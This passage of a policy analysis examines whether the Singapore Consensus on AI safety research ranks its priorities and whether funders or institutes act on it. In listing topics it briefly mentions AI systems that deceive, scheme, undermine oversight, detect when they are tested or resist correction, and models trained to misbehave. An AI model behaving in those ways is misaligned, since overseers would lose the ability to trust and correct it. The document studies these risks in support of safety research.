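The remaining disagreement is about what is holding safety back, which probably varies by risk. For abusive images, companies could do much more with methods they already have, so an agenda limited to research misses a large part of the problem. For loss of control, no developer has a proven method, so better incentives would help mainly by getting companies to look for one and disclose what they find.

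## Does the agreed agenda set priorities, and is it followed?

The Consensus has "research priorities" in its title. The organisers of the 2025 conference say on its website that the event responds to a need for "prioritised" research areas that experts broadly agree are valuable. A funder who can afford only two of several dozen projects would want to know which two to choose, and whether the evidence in the Report supports that choice.

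### From a list to a partial order

The Singapore Consensus (Song and colleagues, 2025) does not rank its three research areas or the topics within them, and it calls so many things "key" that the word doesn't distinguish the more important ones. It therefore gives little help to a funder choosing among them. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) count the Consensus among several good overviews of the field, none of which ranks research directions.

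Bengio and colleagues go further in the 2026 version, describing recent developments in each of the four areas and attaching research priorities to them. In the executive summary, they single out misuse, open-weight models that are nearly as capable as the best closed ones, and AI systems that undermine oversight. They also give a few items a rough deadline. For example, they write that better tests of dangerous capabilities "may be critical on the timescale of several months".

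A note for policymakers then sorts the research into seven policy areas, such as cyberattacks, child safety and mental health, and lists the most urgent directions in each. This is in effect a partial ranking, though nobody presents it as one. The main text has 21 subsections on research topics, and the note refers to 16 of them. The other five cover truthfulness, interaction among several agents, mathematical guarantees of safety, the inner workings of models, and infrastructure for agents. The reference to the last of these is probably missing because of a numbering error, since the note includes ways to identify and authenticate agents. A funder could reasonably infer that explaining what happens inside a model is less urgent than screening orders for synthetic DNA, which the note includes.

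However, the note does not rank the seven policy areas. A government deciding whether to spend money on countering biological weapons or on addressing chatbots that encourage suicidal users would find both on the list, but no advice on how to choose between them.

Bengio and colleagues report a high level of agreement on priorities, but concede that "not all contributors agree on how to best *prioritize*" the research. Both can be true if contributors agree that every topic deserves work but disagree about the order. The Consensus doesn't record who disagreed or about what. A ballot would show where they disagree and take fairly little effort. Each contributor could divide 100 points among the 21 subsections, and the organisers could publish the totals and the spread without names.

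Even a ballot would record only participants' views. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they drafted the text in English and that the contributors come from only some parts of the world. They add that an estimated 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI and 3.7 billion do not use the internet, so most of those people have no part in this conversation.

### Asking researchers and counting papers

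O'Brien and colleagues show that ranking is possible but that the results can be fragile. They invited 515 researchers to take a survey for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents picked the fields they knew and rated topics from a list of 105.

They rated importance, on a scale of one to five, by how far they agreed that solving a topic's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. For tractability, they judged whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to give each topic a score out of 25. These five came out on top:

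| Topic | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
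| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Only three people rated the importance of the top topic. If one of them had chosen four instead of five, its score would have fallen to 19.8 and it would have come third. The invitations went mainly to people who had written leading papers on each topic, so they were rating their own fields, and a high score may partly show that researchers value their own work. O'Brien and colleagues say readers should treat the results as directional.

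Still, four of the five topics are also among the priorities in the 2026 Consensus. The exception is the top one, which Bengio and colleagues discuss only briefly, in connection with forecasting. The two groups chose their topics in different ways, so the similarity between their lists is mildly reassuring.

The survey also links priorities to budgets, which the Consensus does not do. Respondents rated eight topics as highly important but unlikely to yield much for $10 million in two years. Some involve security engineering, such as protecting the supply chain for AI hardware and software, and others involve a deep understanding of how models reason. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that funders with less than $10 million support independent tests of dangerous capabilities, oversight tools and testbeds for groups of agents, and leave AI-specific security to larger, coordinated programmes.

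A funder also needs to know what others already fund. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigns each to one category. Better use of human feedback in training accounted for 39% of the papers, mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) for 24%, and safety evaluations for 11%. The review found no papers on the safety of several AI systems interacting, or on controlling a model that might be working against its developer.

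Delaney and colleagues then asked whether companies would have reason to fill the gaps themselves, because the research would improve their reputation, help them comply with regulation or make their products more useful. Companies have good reason to work on human feedback, since it makes chatbots less likely to offend users. They have much less reason to work on three neglected fields: multi-agent safety, safety by design, and model organisms (models deliberately trained to misbehave). Delaney and colleagues expect slow progress in these fields unless governments, philanthropists or academics step in.

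In 2025, Song and colleagues cited this study when they wrote that work on model organisms was underrepresented. The 2026 Consensus no longer has subsections on model organisms or safety by design, and it has a new one on multi-agent safety. Bengio and colleagues do not explain these changes. Companies may have taken up model organisms after July 2024, when the paper count stops. The count also leaves out unpublished research and does not measure spending. Repeating it for 2025 and 2026 would show whether the topics that lost their subsections still need outside funding.

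### Open-weight models as a test case

Open-weight models are a good test of whether the agenda follows the Report. The Report's second edition has a chapter on them, and the Consensus gave them a subsection five months later. In 2025, Song and colleagues had covered resistance to tampering in one paragraph of a subsection on robustness.

In the Report's chapter, Bengio and colleagues explain why open-weight models are hard to manage. Anyone with the weights can retrain a model on harmful examples, switch off its external filters and run it unmonitored. Developers cannot recall a model once people have copied it. The benefits are also considerable, since researchers can inspect such models and communities with little money can adapt them to their own languages. Bengio and colleagues say a key evidence gap is how well technical defences against misuse work in the real world, and they add that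 the robustness of these defences is hard to test reliably.

The subsection in the 2026 Consensus matches this closely. Bengio and colleagues ask for research on filtering dangerous material out of training data, making models "unlearn" abilities in a way that is hard to reverse, and testing models after deliberately retraining them for harm. Both documents report that filtering resists harmful retraining about ten times better than defences added later. This result concerns dangerous biology, and researchers do not yet know which other abilities filtering works for.

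Safeguards also seem to have become harder to remove. By 2026, the best unlearning methods could withstand several hundred steps of harmful retraining, up from a few dozen for many safeguards in 2025. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, and a determined attacker can still run several hundred steps.

However, the subsection does not cite the Report. Bengio and colleagues justify the priority by pointing out that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only 3 to 12 months and have been involved in many misuse incidents. Casper helped write both documents, so the ideas may have come from shared contributors rather than from the Report, or both groups may have read the same papers.

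Bengio and colleagues made societal resilience a separate area because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. Their framework for it, however, probably came from the Report. Their section on it begins with a link to the Report's chapter on resilience, and both texts have almost the same goal, which is for societies to be able to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm.

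The 2026 Consensus adopts the framework from the Report's chapter but omits the chapter's main warning. In the Report, Bengio and colleagues say that there is little evidence on whether resilience measures work against AI risks. A course that helps people in one country recognise fake videos may not help people in another. The Consensus lists AI literacy as a goal but does not ask for trials of literacy programmes. Its closest request is for research on which levers governments and companies can use to reduce risks. If the agenda simply turned the Report's evidence gaps into research topics, the effectiveness of resilience measures would be near the top.

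### Incidents, industry and what dropped out

Some of the 2026 priorities cannot have come from the Report's February edition. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which is much better at hacking than earlier models, appeared afterwards. According to Bengio and colleagues, new models have increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. They therefore want research on faster ways to repair software, as well as harder tests of what models can attack.

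The child-safety priorities also respond to recent harm. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that photorealistic AI videos appearing to show child sexual abuse rose by more than 26,000% between 2024 and 2025. Such a large percentage suggests a low starting point, but they also cite a UNICEF figure of 1.2 million children in 11 countries who said someone had turned their images into sexual deepfakes within a year.

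An agenda that follows incidents will tend to be late, because the harm has already happened and research takes time. Bengio and colleagues mention a study in which researchers analysed posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT and found a sharp rise in discussion of emotional dependence nearly six months before journalists reported on it. Regular studies of this kind could help detect problems sooner and inform both the Report and the Consensus.

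Much of the other new material concerns AI agents, and here the stated reason is demand from industry. Companies want to use agents but worry about their reliability and security. The 2026 conference therefore also produced a companion report on managing agents, with ten principles arranged by stage:

- **Design and development:** least privilege, traceable identity and auditability.
- **Testing and deployment:** validated deployment, adversarial resilience and multi-agent stability.
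- **Operation and monitoring:** runtime assurance, interruptibility, legibility and human oversight.

For an agent that pays a company's invoices, least privilege would mean access to invoices but not to staff salaries. Traceable identity and auditability would let an accountant find out later which agent made a payment, and interruptibility would let someone stop the agent halfway through. Bengio and colleagues say that mature tools already exist for some principles, while systems of many agents remain a research problem. The principles are mostly advice for organisations that build or use agents, so they are little help in ranking research.

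New topics took up space, and some older ones shrank or disappeared from the main text:

| Topic | 2025 Consensus | 2026 Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Part of a subsection on robustness | Own subsection |
| Interaction among several agents | Part of a subsection on robustness testing | Own subsection and a principle in the companion report |
| Measurement science | Own subsection | Partly absorbed into system evaluations |
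| Model organisms | Own subsection | No subsection |
| Safety by design | Own subsection | Part of a subsection on quantitative verification |
| Corrigibility (whether an AI system accepts correction or shutdown) | Part of a subsection on controlling very powerful AI | No separate topic; the companion report covers interruptibility |

The change to measurement science is the most surprising. Song and colleagues had argued that better measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins. For example, if a test of a dangerous ability could be wrong by a factor of ten, a cautious regulator would have to set the limit ten times lower than otherwise. They noted that methods from the insurance industry can miss harms that interact or have no obvious price. The 2026 Consensus keeps the concern about poor benchmarks and adds research on models that recognise when they are being tested, but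 it drops the broader call for ways to quantify risk. The Report's second edition found that reliable testing before release had become harder, which seems like a reason to give measurement more space.

The agenda follows the Report on some subjects and recent events or industry demand on others. If the organisers published the participants' drafting comments and the changes that followed, readers could see how much each contributed. A simpler step would be to state beside each priority which evidence gap in the Report it addresses, if any.

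### Has anyone acted on it?

It is hard to establish whether the Singapore Consensus has influenced research. Bengio and colleagues hope that it will inform research funding. In the main text of the 2026 version, they describe recent research on most topics but do not credit any of it to the 2025 agenda. The list of topics is also so broad that almost any AI safety grant would fit it.

A grant call can match the Consensus's priorities without being a response to it. AI Singapore announced *AI RESEARCH-GOVERNANCE* (2025) on 15 April 2025, eleven days before the conference. The call's themes include "alignment and safety" and "evaluation and trust", and it offers up to S$1.2 million per project for up to three years. Joint teams can receive up to S$900,000 for technical experts and S$300,000 for researchers in the humanities and social sciences.

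Joint testing by national institutes may offer better evidence of whether the agenda is followed. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) appears alongside summaries of joint tests by the Singaporean and South Korean institutes. The institutes gave AI agents 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer service and checked whether the agents leaked sensitive data. Agents could complete a task correctly and still mishandle the data, so checking only the result would miss the problem. In a separate challenge, participants from 14 countries across Asia-Pacific tested AI applications for leaks in English and regional languages and found that protections were inconsistent.

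Both exercises fit the Consensus, which asks for tests that resemble real work and for safety benchmarks in many languages. Staff from both institutes have also contributed to the Consensus. But Singapore AISI does not describe either exercise as a response to it, and institutes whose job is to test AI systems would probably have run something similar anyway.

Some funding for societal resilience came before the Consensus made it a main area in July 2026. According to the Report, by February 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute had awarded seed grants of up to £200,000 each, and up to £4 million in total, for projects to protect societal systems. The OpenAI Foundation had pledged $25 billion to causes including technical solutions to AI resilience, though Bengio and colleagues do not say how much of it will go to resilience.

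Singapore's autumn 2026 proposals for a UN framework convention and an incident-reporting pilot also resemble themes of the Consensus, which recommends shared incident reporting in both versions. A connection is plausible, since Singapore convened both conferences. But incident reporting is a common idea in AI policy, and Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell had included it among their 15 policies before the first conference.

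Specific requests that are not yet common practice would be a better test of influence. Bengio and colleagues suggest that developers share filters for removing bioweapon protocols and child abuse material from training data, since no developer gains from keeping such content. They also ask for basic measures of how far AI companies have automated their own research, including how researchers divide work between people and AI. If several developers adopt a common filter and cite the Consensus as a reason, that would be good evidence of its influence. A general increase in papers on the listed topics would be weaker evidence, because the same incidents may have prompted both the papers and the list.
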